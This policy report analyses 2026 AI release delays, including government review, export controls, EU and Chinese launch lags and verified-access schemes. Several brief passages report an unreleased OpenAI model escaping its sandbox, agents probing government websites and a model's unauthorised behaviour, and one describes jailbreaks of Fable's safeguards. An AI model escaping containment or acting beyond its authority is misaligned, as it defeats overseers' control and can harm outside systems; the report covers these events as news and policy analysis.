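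Google missed an announced release date in 2026, but the reported causes had little to do with safety. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the company's next major model would come out in June. According to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), that model never appeared. Google instead unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after delays that Reuters also reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Axios attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg reported that some employees found the new model's performance lacking, which Google denied.

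A shortage of computing power can also slow a launch. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. A company that short of computing power has a reason to release a model gradually, regardless of its safety test results.

### Delays that companies chose

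OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer and better aligned. No law required this work. Safety work delayed the release by at most seven months, since some of it also made GPT-4 a better product and OpenAI would have needed time to prepare a launch anyway.

Testing periods seem to have shrunk since GPT-4. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that competition had led OpenAI to give staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

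Developers can shorten testing without doing less of it, because computers can do part of the work in parallel. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated attempts to break its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). That would take about three days on 10,000 chips, compared with about 80 years on one. Human work can't be sped up in the same way, and OpenAI still spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

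An AI company can also hold back one way of using a model until the safeguards for that use are ready. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT before it let outside developers connect their own software to the model, so a single release date would not show how much longer those developers waited.

OpenAI's longest recent delays followed safety problems with its own models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some of the training. OpenAI had also paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Astra came out on 3 September, so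 that pause can hardly have delayed it by more than a month.

OpenAI's second pause in training ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. A pause in training delays future models by an unknown amount. This one might have delayed every later model by the full 11 days, or by less if researchers used the time for work they would otherwise have done afterwards.

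During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also announced that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Mills reports that OpenAI scrapped the model altogether. OpenAI released the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers did get a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, lists among that week's releases.

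OpenAI made this choice itself, but the whole industry was under pressure to answer for its models. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI may therefore have delayed partly because it expected regulation.

Pausing alone also helps competitors, so companies prefer to pause together. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and no longer promised to stop while others continued. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rival developers. Both positions fit the three-firm example.

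### The government steps in

OpenAI and Anthropic had let government researchers test their models before release since 2024. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which turned this practice into a broader scheme. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

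The 30-day review period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public gets the model after those partners, so its wait could be longer than 30 days. For example, a full 30-day review followed by two weeks with partners would take 44 days.

The order describes the scheme as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could lawfully require licences only under an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one passed by Congress.

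Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

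The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. This account comes from Anthropic, which was defending its product, but the company also reports that the government's testers judged its safeguards extremely strong.

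On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public got the model back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

The legal basis for restricting access to the model was weak. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the export rules a strained fit for that purpose. The government could in principle have listed the model as a controlled item, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025. Anthropic might have won in court, but the dispute ended in less than three weeks, which is quick for litigation. Bove also points out that a company with federal contracts and an upcoming share sale had good reasons to avoid open hostility.

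In the week Mythos partly returned, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

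OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch that day. Outsiders don't usually know when a model would have launched without a review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release. The review therefore delayed the open launch by at least 12 days.

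### Astra and Gemini under an unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. They reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders could not establish, including which models the scheme covers and who may read it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release it.

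GPT-6 Astra was the first major test. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model this rating, the highest in its own risk scheme, after it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits. GPT-5.6 had not reached that level. If the public's wait depended on measured danger, it should have been longer for Astra than for GPT-5.6.

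Astra seems to have waited less. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) confirms that the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". OpenAI may have made up for the greater danger with stronger safeguards. The government may also have examined Astra before the announcement, in which case any delay was not public. When review takes place before a launch instead of interrupting it, the actual delay can grow even if the public sees almost no wait.

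The public wait for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was longer, at 13 days. On 30 September, Google gave the model only to a group of cybersecurity specialists and set no date for a general release. It was also voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general availability in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. Developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's two main paid AI plans could use the model that day, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

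It is unclear how much of those 13 days was due to the government. Google said that releasing a model this capable safely required a phased approach, and it wanted feedback from testers before going further. It might have phased the release even without the framework, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed.

### Days of delay and months between models

Whether 12 or 19 days is a long time depends on how soon the next model arrives.

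| Episode in 2026 | Who decided | The public's wait | Gap between releases, for comparison | Wait as a share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | US government | 19 days | 84 days, Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | At least 12 days | 69 days, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | At least 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra phased launch | OpenAI | A few days | 75 days, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably under 10% |
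| Gemini 4 Argon limited release | Google, while taking part in the government process | 13 days | Nearly a year, Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 | About 4% |

The Gemini percentage is low mainly because Google went so long without a new flagship. OpenAI's would also be low if measured from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 in September 2026, since 12 days is about 3 percent of that gap. But the shorter gaps between versions are a better comparison for a company's revenue, because a model stops being the company's best when any newer version appears. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's top model for ten weeks, and the public couldn't use it for nearly two of them.

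Leading developers now release a new top version every ten to twelve weeks. The order's full 30 days would take up more than a third of that period. If every model waited that long, each would come out later, but new models would still arrive ten to twelve weeks apart. The wait would overlap with the weeks developers already spend on their own tests, so it would delay each model by less than 30 days.

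A queue at the reviewing agency would delay releases even longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the limited release of Gemini 4 all came within a few days in late September. If three developers submit models in the same week and the agency can examine only one at a time, the third could wait three times as long as the first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will get.

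Delays also differ in what customers can use in the meantime. People waiting for GPT-5.6 still had GPT-5.5 at the same price per token, so OpenAI kept earning money from them. Fable's users had to go back to an older model that cost half as much. Anyone who had built Fable into a product also had to undo that work, though there cannot have been many such products because Fable had been on the market for only three days.

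### An unknown standard

In June 2026 developers did not know how long a government review would take or what a model had to do to pass. If they had known that every review would take 30 days, they could have started each one 30 days earlier without delaying the release. Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. When Trump signed the order, Ball had warned that it would make approval compulsory in practice, and he saw Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

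The Fable case supports him on the standard. Anthropic launched the model with what it called its strongest safeguards ever, but didn't learn that they were inadequate until customers were using it. Anthropic received about 90 minutes' warning, according to Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It adds that the administration's earlier fights with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a company that officials disliked.

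Part of the problem was that the industry had no agreed way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. With such a scale, officials could still disagree about what score justifies withdrawing a model, but a developer could at least estimate the risk of withdrawal before launch.

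The framework finished in August may have reduced this uncertainty for companies that have seen it. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, expected that a final version could clear up weeks of uncertainty. The launches of Astra and Gemini 4 went more smoothly than those in June, which is consistent with that expectation. A newcomer that has never dealt with the reviewers is in a worse position because it cannot look up the rules, and neither can a customer who wants to know whether a model might become unavailable after three days.

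The 12 and 19 days probably understate the effect of June's events on releases, because they leave out launches that companies postponed or scaled down to avoid the same treatment. Nobody has published a count of those launches.

### The dispute over informal licensing

OpenAI complied with the government's request but argued in the same announcement that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the cyber defenders it is supposed to help. It described the preview as a short-term step towards a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in avoiding such restrictions, but its point about defenders does not depend on that, because a hospital that is not on the list of trusted partners cannot use the new model to find flaws in its own systems.

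Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay makes it harder to earn the money back. The release dates support his claim that this period is short. He adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. Ball joined OpenAI in 2026, so he too has an interest in the matter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the related argument that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

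The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, is more worried about the government's power over developers than about delays. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that no later agreement was therefore truly voluntary. In its hypothetical example, an administration could secretly name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Adam Conner wrote both this critique and the October article on the framework's open questions, so they are not independent assessments.

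Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress authorise temporary restrictions that would be publicly disclosed and that the courts could review and Congress could overrule. Anthropic, the company that lost the most in June, also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

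Several critics of the process accept a short wait. Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed that developers give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The order allows a wait of about the same length. The James Madison Institute writes approvingly of Ball and Frazier's plan but warns that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. The disagreement is mostly about who can prolong the wait, for what reasons, and whether anyone can appeal.

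The case for waiting is that defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. The Congressional Research Service thinks a review window may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and ways to abuse a model earlier. For example, a two-week wait that cost a developer and its customers $100 million in total would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, but one point does not seem far-fetched for a model that can break into well-defended networks.

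The benefit of a delay depends on what happens during it. According to the same analysis, a review may be too short to find the danger, or may not cover a developer that declines to take part. A two-week delay also helps little if the companies responsible for the software take two months to fix a flaw that reviewers find. And if attackers can already do the same thing with an older or freely downloadable model, holding back the new one doesn't protect anyone. Anthropic's tests suggest that this was true of the flaws that led to Fable's withdrawal.

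## Launch dates in Europe and China compared with the United States

When a company releases the same product in two places under different rules, the earlier launch date is a rough estimate of when the later launch would have happened without the stricter rules. Some lag would exist without any regulation, because companies also tend to launch at home first, add languages later and ration scarce computing power.

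### How often Europe waits

The broadest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its models in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Europeans had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the time only once, in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days late. Software developers there could connect to it from the first day.

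The study counts 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. The total seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68. A model that was late in both places would therefore count twice.

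Most of the regulatory cases involve data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed launches, but the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and enforcement had not begun.

These attributions depend on public sources, often the companies' own explanations. The count also gives a minor research model the same weight as a flagship, and it leaves out products built on the models. That last omission may explain why the study found that delays became rarer over time, with none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, while Markeviciute (2026) describes a growing number of technology companies holding back features in the EU. The recent disputes are mostly about assistants that access people's phones, messages and accounts.

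### Which law the companies blamed

Besides the AI Act, two European laws come up repeatedly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists several of the older cases below. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK.

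| Product | United States | European Union | Lag | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025, in eight member states | 9 to 10 months | Regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
| OpenAI's Sora video tool | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | Regulation in general |
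| Meta's Llama 4 (downloadable) | April 2025 | Licence excludes EU residents and companies | No release | Unpredictable regulation |
| Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B (downloadable) | June 2025 | Licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | No release | None in the licence |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | None | |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Announced June 2026, for iOS 27 | Still missing in early November 2026 | Open | DMA |
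| Siri AI on Mac | Announced June 2026, for macOS 27 | Same release | None | |
| Meta's Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 90 days | Unclear |

None of these companies blamed the AI Act alone. The size of the fines may partly explain this. For a large company, the maximum is 4 percent of worldwide turnover under the GDPR and 10 percent under the DMA, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Regulators have also already enforced the two older laws. In April 2025, for example, they fined Apple €500 million under the DMA.

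Under the Llama licence, Europeans may still use a product that contains the model, but a European company may not build one. No regulator had demanded this restriction. Meta had said in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. Tencent, a Chinese company, shows similar caution in its licence.

### Data protection and Meta's delays

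Meta's 18-month lag was partly due to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU. In June 2024 the commission asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, and said it could not offer its assistant in Europe for the time being. When the assistant launched there, Meta had not trained it on EU users' data.

The rules remained unsettled. In April 2025, as Slaughter and May note, the same regulator began investigating whether X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train its Grok models, and a German consumer association warned Meta about its own plans. The UK has nearly the same data protection law, yet companies held back fewer models there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, clearer guidance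 could shorten the delays without weakening the law. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament is considering a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, partly to make the data rules more workable for AI.

Many European policymakers suspect that companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A test that Meta ran in October 2024 counts against this explanation, at least for Meta. The company began using facial recognition to detect scam advertisements and help people recover hacked accounts. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta left the identity checks out of the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois. Texas and Illinois have strict biometric data laws, and withholding a feature there does not put pressure on the EU. Meta's text-based social network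 Threads, which is not an AI product, also reached the EU five months late in 2023, probably because of privacy concerns, according to Euronews (2025).

The delay for Muse, an agent that can book trips and buy things for its users, is harder to interpret. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached the UK two weeks before the EU. The UK has neither the AI Act nor the DMA, but its users still waited about 76 of the 90 days that EU users did. Those two laws could explain the last two weeks, but most of the lag must have another cause. Data protection law could be one, because it applies in both places, and *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) mentions continuing concern about the agent's access to user data. Meta may also have been expanding in stages, since its local shopping and travel partners in the EU were not ready at launch.

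### Apple and the DMA

Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that Europeans would get its new assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to all four devices, while the DMA's access rules cover only the iPhone and iPad operating systems. The difference must therefore result from the DMA's access rules or Apple's strategy towards them.

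Apple argues that the DMA would force it to let any company's assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords or alter files. Apple proposed an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely get the same features, to be introduced gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

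The Commission disputes nearly all of this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU". ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports his claim that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which rival assistants would not have had an equal chance to compete for iPhone users. According to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026), a Commission question-and-answer page in August also contradicted Apple's version.

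Apple could launch Siri AI if it gave rivals equal access at the same time, but it chose not to launch on those terms, so the delay was not strictly required. The security risk it describes is real, but Apple also benefits if rival assistants arrive 18 months after its own.

Several observers see the delay as a bargaining move. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple is trying to pressure the Commission, and that he considered about five more months the best case in October. *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (mobiFlip, 2026) calls the legal argument a pretext, because Apple could have launched without certain features. It suspects that the product is unfinished; many languages were missing even from the test version. Apple's chief executive had a call with the EU's technology chief within weeks of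 the announcement, which the Commission described as constructive (Reuters, *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*).

The launch of Apple Intelligence gives the bargaining theory some support. Apple blamed the DMA for its delay in Europe too, then launched it on European iPhones five months after the American release, although the law had not changed. But a company might also wait five months to work out how to comply. It is hard for outsiders to tell caution from bargaining before a launch, and sometimes afterwards as well.

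### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on personal information and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data and a step that asked users to confirm their age. The four-week suspension probably cost far more than those changes.

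*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measures how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' output. It compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban was announced. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days, then recovered. Data on Google searches and traffic on the anonymity network Tor suggest that many Italians found ways around the block.

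The 50 percent figure covers only two days and counts activity on GitHub, which is an imperfect measure of useful work. It also measures the disruption from suddenly losing a tool, whereas people waiting for a new product still have whatever they used before.

A second paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), weakens the result further. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. During the ban, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban changed how people worked, but even the direction of the effect depends on their experience and what the economists measured.

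### What the GDPR did to apps

The earlier figure that a third of apps in Google's store disappeared comes from the working paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which uses data on 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. The number of new apps also fell by about half in the quarters after GDPR took effect.

The missing new apps matter more than the closures, because many of the apps that closed had few users. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones also removes some that would have succeeded. Janssen and colleagues estimated this loss with a model of demand and entry, which produced the fall of about a third in consumer surplus. The estimate compares simulated long-run markets with and without the law, and it does not count the value of privacy.

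The data on exits and entry lack a good comparison group of unaffected apps, because Google's store is global and the GDPR covers any app that serves Europeans. Google was also removing low-quality apps during those years. Some of the fall might have happened without the law, though a sudden halving of entry just as it took effect is hard to put down to chance.

The finding is more informative about start-ups that build on AI models than about the large companies that train them. The evidence on the large companies is mostly of delayed launches.

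### China's registration system

China goes further than the EU by requiring official clearance before a public launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials take this to include almost any chatbot.

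The developer first tests its own model. China's technical requirements, published in February 2024, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, many of them political. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it ought to answer, which is in effect a legal limit on mistaken refusals.

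The developer then sends the results, the test questions, its user agreement and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model themselves before passing the application to the national office, which issues a filing number. An app that only connects to a model already on file goes through a simpler provincial registration.

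Nobody outside the agency can calculate an average approval time, because it publishes approvals but not application dates. One indication is Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, which opened to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later but only 16 days after the rules took effect. The agency approved 238 services in 2024, or about 20 a month, for a total of 302 by the end of that year. Approvals were therefore not completely blocked, but an individual applicant could still have waited for months.

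Chinese developers still release quickly, largely because the rules cover public services in China, not research, publication of weights or sales abroad. A developer can publish a model's weights worldwide while its Chinese chatbot is still under review. Once a chatbot is cleared, the developer also seems able to upgrade its model without a comparable wait, so the delay falls mainly on a company's first public service. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and offered the model in its own app the same day.

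Foreign companies are in a worse position. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that Chinese users will also have to wait for Siri AI. The approvals published up to the end of 2024 include no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about the review itself, because American companies have their own reasons for staying out of China.

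### Prices before tax

Developers don't appear to charge Europeans more, though they could if European compliance noticeably raised costs. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one set of dollar prices per token for all the countries they serve, and the surcharge for regional processing is not specific to Europe.

Subscriptions look more expensive in Europe mainly because the advertised price includes value-added tax. In 2025 Google charged $19.99 a month for its main AI plan in the United States, before sales tax, and €21.99 in Germany. Without the 19 percent tax, the German price was €18.48. At the March 2025 exchange rate that was $19.96, almost the same as the American price. At September's rate it was $21.62, 8 percent more than the American price, because the dollar had fallen and not because regulation had changed.

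DeepSeek also charged nearly the same prices in China and abroad. In early 2025, R1 cost Chinese developers 4 yuan per million input tokens and 16 yuan per million output tokens. Its dollar prices were $0.55 and $2.19, which matched the yuan prices at the exchange rate of the time.

A developer that charges the same prices everywhere might be spreading the cost of European compliance over all its customers. Americans would then pay part of it, and a comparison of prices between regions would miss it. However, the amount per customer would be tiny, because the compliance costs estimated so far are small and Europe accounts for only part of each developer's sales.

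## Who may use the most capable models, and on what terms

Two people who pay the same price for a model on the same day may still be able to use different capabilities. Developers and governments limit access by organisation, by verified identity or profession, by nationality or place, and by the subject of a request. Several of these limits can apply to one person. For example, a German virologist may be unable to join a scheme that admits only American organisations, and the public model may pass her questions to a weaker one.

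### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain critical software and infrastructure. Members used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. In early June, Anthropic added members from industries such as power, water, hospitals and phone networks but declined to name them, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*.

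On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that the company had recently considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The model itself had not become less dangerous. Glasswing members got the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards. Most people, previously excluded because access was limited to certain organisations, could now use the model with restrictions on certain subjects, while the less restricted version stayed with selected partners.

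Organisations that Anthropic had not selected had no clear way to get access, and at the June launch an Anthropic executive told Axios that there was no timeline for a broader scheme. In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that its Cyber Verification Program, which already offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer hacking safeguards, would add Mythos models. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes.

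### Proving who you are

OpenAI has relied more on checking identity. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for outdated versions. For a verified security worker, the same model writes the program. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for defenders of critical infrastructure, also tests the program against a live system. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

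The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. OpenAI may still refuse the application. Red is open only to organisations.

Both companies also have access programs for biology. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. OpenAI offers special access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

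| Scheme | Who can join | What members get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that pass vetting | Advanced hacking abilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
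| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| OpenAI's life-science special access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses |

Blue has become somewhat less useful as new models have come out. GPT-6 Sol refuses its members less often, but they still face the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra. Until it does, a self-employed security tester who has passed every check must choose between the best model and the more permissive one.

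### Nationality and government approval

The export controls of June 2026 were the first that the United States is known to have placed on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. They applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, so Americans lost access too.

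A lasting rule of this kind would create work for customers as well as developers, and the customers' costs would not appear in the developer's accounts or price list. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule could apply when a foreign employee uses a sales tool or coding program that sends text to the restricted model in the background. The employer would need to know which model each of its tools uses and the nationality of everyone who uses those tools.

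The government kept some influence over access after it lifted the controls. It had approved the first American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. That same week, according to Sam Altman, officials began approving GPT-5.6's early customers one at a time. *Made with Fable 5.1* shows that in September only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on adding others in the US and abroad.

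It is unclear how much of the choice still belongs to the companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government mandated the preview of GPT-5.6, while OpenAI described a request. The review framework is unpublished, so a foreign hospital that wants Mythos cannot tell whether it lacks access because of Anthropic's caution, an official's objection or a backlog.

### What happens to a blocked request

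People outside these schemes mostly face limits on particular subjects. Classifiers check each request to Fable for signs of hacking, biology or chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier fires, an Opus model answers instead of Fable, and the user sees a notice. The subscription fee stays the same, so the user gets less for it.

At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. Nearly all of those users were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 involves someone planning an attack, and the classifiers fire in 500 of those 10,000, then 499 of the 500 flagged sessions involve harmless users, even if the classifiers always catch the attacker.

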